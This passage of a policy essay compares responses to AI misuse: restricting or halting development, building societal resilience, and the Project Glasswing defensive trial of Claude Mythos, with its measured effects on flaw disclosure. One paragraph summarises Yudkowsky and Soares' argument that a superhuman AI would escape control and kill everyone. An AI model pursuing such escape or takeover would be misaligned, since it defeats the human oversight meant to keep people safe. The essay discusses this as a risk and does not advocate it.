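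Hendrycks and colleagues propose several layers of protection and don't expect any of them to be perfect. If defenders can't win in biology, a few years' delay could still be very valuable. But a ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills may already be late. Models do better than experts on written virology tests, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the most capable models in general ability.

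### Not building it at all

In 2000, Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up research that was too dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call for the same approach to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anybody uses anything like present methods to build a machine far more capable than people, it will kill everyone. No later defence would help, they say, because the machine would be better at finding weaknesses than people are at fixing them. They want an international ban on developing such machines.

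This argument is much stronger for an AI that escapes control than for one that helps a hacker, since people have experience recovering from hacks. But refusal also has one advantage against misuse, which is that governments can watch a limited number of data centres instead of everybody who might download a model. That advantage shrinks as training gets cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw keeping more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring, and Toner uses eight chips in a basement as an example of what export controls can't stop.

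Hendrycks and colleagues object that a voluntary halt won't last because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. Without a way to verify the halt, each country would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue too. But the chip licences, inspections and cameras that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against smuggling could help verify it. Toner doubts that location checks in chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might eventually help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

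Even a perfectly enforced halt wouldn't remove GLM-5.3 from anybody's computer. It could prevent worse capabilities from spreading, but it would also prevent whatever good the next models would have done.

### Adaptation, and an attack on a waterworks

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between restricting an AI capability and adapting to it, much as people can respond to climate change by cutting emissions or by building sea walls. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. Society can make a harmful use less likely (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit and repair the damage (remedy). One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure.

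A town's water utility, for example, could avoid some attacks by taking its control computers off the public internet, and governments could agree to help one another catch the hackers. For defence, the utility could use AI to find and fix flaws in its systems, and warn other utilities about an attacker's methods so that the same methods don't work again. Remedies would include a backup water supply, a rehearsed plan for restarting the pumps, and compensation for people who lost money.

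Modest improvements at each stage can combine into a large one. If attackers try 100 times a year, succeed one time in ten and cut off a town's water for 20 days with each success, the towns together lose 200 days of water a year. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate and the length of each outage would reduce that to 25 days, an eighth of the original harm, without the towns needing any control over the model.

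This works less well when even one successful attack would be intolerable. Halving the deaths in a pandemic that would have killed 100 million people still leaves 50 million dead. Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. People first have to agree there is a problem, and then someone needs the money and skill to address it.

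Toner would deal with the slowness by starting work during the adaptation buffer, before the capability spreads. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people with laboratory work. She wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

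### What can people finish in four to seven months?

For hacking, the buffer is about four to seven months if it lasts as long as the capability lag AISI measured in July 2026. Some defences take much less time and others much more.

| Defence | Time needed | Done in four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Software makers patch a flaw that attackers are already using | Half within 9 days of detecting the attack; 34 days on average | Usually |
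| A utility takes a controller off the public internet and changes its password | Days or weeks, if it has a technician | Yes |
| American laboratories adopt the new DNA screening rules | About 11 months | No |
| Scientists develop a vaccine and regulators authorise it | Almost 11 months for covid-19 | No |
| Half the world's people get vaccinated | About two years for covid-19 | No |
| Utilities replace their old control systems | Years | No |

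The patching times, which come from research cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), suggest that software makers could fix most known flaws well before the buffer ended. But their customers have to install the patches. Many of NotPetya's victims had not installed Microsoft's patch in the fifteen weeks it was available before the attack.

A buffer helps less with old control systems. A country that needs ten years to replace them, working at a steady pace, will have replaced about 5 per cent after six months. If developers held back the weights for two more years, it would have replaced 25 per cent. A buffer of this length gives the country time to protect its most important plants and disconnect some others, but not to make the whole system safe.

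In biology, defenders who are warned about a model also won't know which disease to prepare for. Scientists began designing covid-19 vaccines as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence, in January 2020. They couldn't have started if they had known only that a model could help someone make a pathogen. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut vaccine development to 100 days, but the 100 days would begin only once scientists had identified the threat.

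The preparations have to work against many diseases. Toner, who says she isn't an expert in the field, suggests stockpiling protective equipment, watching for new outbreaks, developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and building factories that can quickly switch to making a new vaccine. Governments can buy masks within a few months if factories have spare capacity, but they can't count on having a new drug by then.

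Defenses that arrive late can still help. If the vaccine factory opens a year after the dangerous model appears, it can still be used in every later outbreak. People would be most exposed between the model's release and the factory's opening, so even a temporary delay in publishing the model's weights could help.

### A trial with Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. Under this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, they could use the model only for defence, such as looking for flaws in their own products and in open-source software. The twelve launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. IBM announced in May that it had joined, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

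The Hacker News (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. According to Anthropic, the model rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source projects as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6 per cent were real flaws and the rest were false alarms, and that only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

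The companies would have found some flaws without the model. To estimate how much it helped, Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. Relative to those firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported.

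Comparing the two groups' changes over time should remove the effect of anything that helped them all equally, such as better AI models that anyone could use. But Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random; it picked large American companies whose software much of the world depends on. If those companies were already planning to spend more on security in 2026, Mosk's estimate of Mythos's effect would include some of the results of that spending. The Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules. Other non-Chinese firms also reported more flaws during the same months, which suggests that something besides early access to Mythos contributed to the increase.

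Mosk checks for some of these problems. He finds no sign that the Chinese firms became more secretive after the launch, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better. He also compares the Glasswing firms with large non-Chinese firms, but this comparison has to end before June, when Anthropic gave the model to many more organisations without naming them. The results are fair evidence that Mythos helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They also measure the benefit over whatever AI the other firms were using, so they don't show how AI as a whole affected security.

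The share of Glasswing firms' newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds from 1.4 per cent. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while the number that attackers exploited didn't change. It is still reassuring that the extra disclosures apparently didn't help attackers exploit more flaws.

Outside researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' software didn't get access to the Mythos model. Mosk found that they reported about half as many flaws as before in the products of Glasswing firms, which had access, and more in other firms' products. Some companies without the model may therefore have benefited indirectly. Even so, restricting Mythos to selected firms made their software safer relative to everyone else's, and people in many countries use equipment from excluded firms such as Huawei and Lenovo.

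Fixing open-source software went much more slowly. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted the findings in Anthropic's record. Only 9.8 per cent had reached the volunteers or companies that maintain the software, and only 0.8 per cent had been fixed. VulnCheck's business is tracking software flaws, and its total includes findings that may prove minor or false. But its explanation for the delay is plausible, since people still have to check each report, contact the maintainer and agree on a fix.

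Glasswing therefore worked best for companies that already had large security teams. They used the head start to find flaws and kept up with the repairs. Five months was long enough to find the flaws in much of the open-source software that everyone else relies on, but not to fix them.

### Making resilience ordinary policy

Kapoor and Narayanan would spend more on protecting people who can't keep up with attackers. They want security experts to use AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and they want to reward anyone who finds flaws in software that technology companies don't make. In biology, trusted experts could try to use AI to make dangerous compounds and report any controls that failed to stop them. These measures work whether or not attackers use AI, and whichever model they use.

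They also object to the power that strict nonproliferation would give governments. In their view, a restriction needs a stronger justification if it guards against a harm that hasn't happened, burdens companies that haven't caused it, or avoids the normal process of making laws. A government enforcing nonproliferation might begin by restricting chips, then ban open-weight models, then require approval for every new release. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

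The main weakness of their plan, which they acknowledge, is that resilience requires lawmakers to find the money, agencies to work together and thousands of local organisations to act. They don't think the American federal government is good at this. By contrast, a president can restrict an AI company with one order. Such restrictions are also morally satisfying, because they mainly burden the companies that created the danger.

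Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments need to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, and that neglecting resilience will make the damage worse when nonproliferation fails. That is a good reason to fund resilience now, but it doesn't protect hospitals that are still waiting for the money. They accept that limited restrictions, such as testing models before release to give defenders more time, may help in the short run, which in practice brings them close to Toner's position.

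### Watching everyone

Resilience depends on society surviving the first attacks and learning from them. Bostrom considers technologies so destructive that society might not survive those attacks. Even a large reduction in the number of people who want destruction might then do little to prevent disaster. One such person might be enough to devastate civilization, or it might take a million. If each tenfold range between those numbers is equally likely, halving the number of would-be attackers prevents the disaster in only about 5 per cent of cases.

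Governments would then need preventive policing good enough to stop practically every attempt. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings as they come in. If it detects something suspicious, it alerts an officer, who can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. Encryption wouldn't hide anything, because the cameras could record the screen. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world income.

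Every country would have to monitor its citizens, because a state that refused could become a base for somebody planning a deadly global pandemic. According to Bostrom, reliable protection would therefore require global governance strong enough to make every state comply. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because a laboratory might publish a dangerous discovery only days before somebody used it.

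Bostrom acknowledges that this could lead to tyranny. A dictator could use the system to detect a rebellion before it began, and a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a surveillance system kept ready for emergencies "turnkey totalitarianism". He also says the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few cities had been destroyed.

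Bostrom replies that several independent bodies could be required to agree before anyone saw the recordings, and that viewers would see only what they needed. A system designed carefully in peacetime might also keep a frightened government from building a worse one after an attack. But those bodies would have to stay independent for decades under governments with strong reasons to control them. Bostrom doesn't say whether the protection is worth the danger. He also describes narrower measures for biology, such as background checks on laboratory staff and a few closely monitored DNA suppliers. These would protect against fewer threats, but hardly anyone would be under surveillance.

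### Three disagreements that matter

The length of the buffer matters most for hacking. With a six-month buffer, a software company can fix most of its known flaws, but a waterworks can't replace its equipment. Two and a half years would let the waterworks do much more. Toner would accept a delay in publishing model weights to gain some of that time. Kapoor and Narayanan think anyone can gain a few months at most, so they would put the effort into repairs.

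In biology, even people who agree on the buffer's length can disagree about what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage because a pathogen copies itself faster than people can develop a cure. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker must first obtain materials, equipment and practical skill, and that society can make each of these harder to get. Both can be right, because defenders have many chances to stop a plot before anybody releases the pathogen and far fewer afterwards. The case for restricting models therefore depends on how reliably the defences before release work, and the tests of DNA suppliers give little reason to rely on those defences yet.

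How much surveillance is tolerable depends on how bad the threatened disaster is and how good the evidence for it is. Registering the owners of advanced chips affects far fewer people than filming everyone on earth. Many people might accept constant filming if it were the only way to save a billion lives, but they would want better evidence than a thought experiment. That evidence might arrive too late to build the surveillance system Bostrom describes.

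### What Washington and Beijing could do together

American and Chinese companies develop most of the best models, so the two governments could make misuse harder everywhere. In the essays for Brookings, Kyle Chan proposes that they share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including examples of what they asked and probably intended. A group banned by an American company could then find it harder to start again with a Chinese one. He also suggests emergency communication channels. If an attack seemed to come from one country, the other's government could use them to ask about it before deciding how to respond.

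Some of the information would be awkward to share. A list of suspicious requests reveals what a company's monitoring can detect, and American companies accuse some hackers of working for the Chinese state. The two governments would also have no record of what someone did with a downloaded model on their own computer. Qi Haotian accepts much of Chan's plan but recommends building trust first through small, specific projects, such as safeguards in both countries to keep AI models from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

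The United States and China have reason to help each other even while they compete. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure nuclear and chemical weapons materials in Russia because terrorists who got hold of them could have attacked Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States should encourage China to keep track of its AI chips for the same reason. In Lima in 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng, who also wrote for Brookings, considers that agreement largely symbolic but thinks it shows that the rivals can agree on which dangers are unacceptable.

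Zheng also argues that two countries aren't enough, because malicious users could turn to a third. He would start with an agreement between Washington and Beijing, then extend it through the United Nations. Michael O'Hanlon doubts that any of this will work while the major powers use advanced technology against one another. He urges China and Taiwan to find a way of living together that both can accept.
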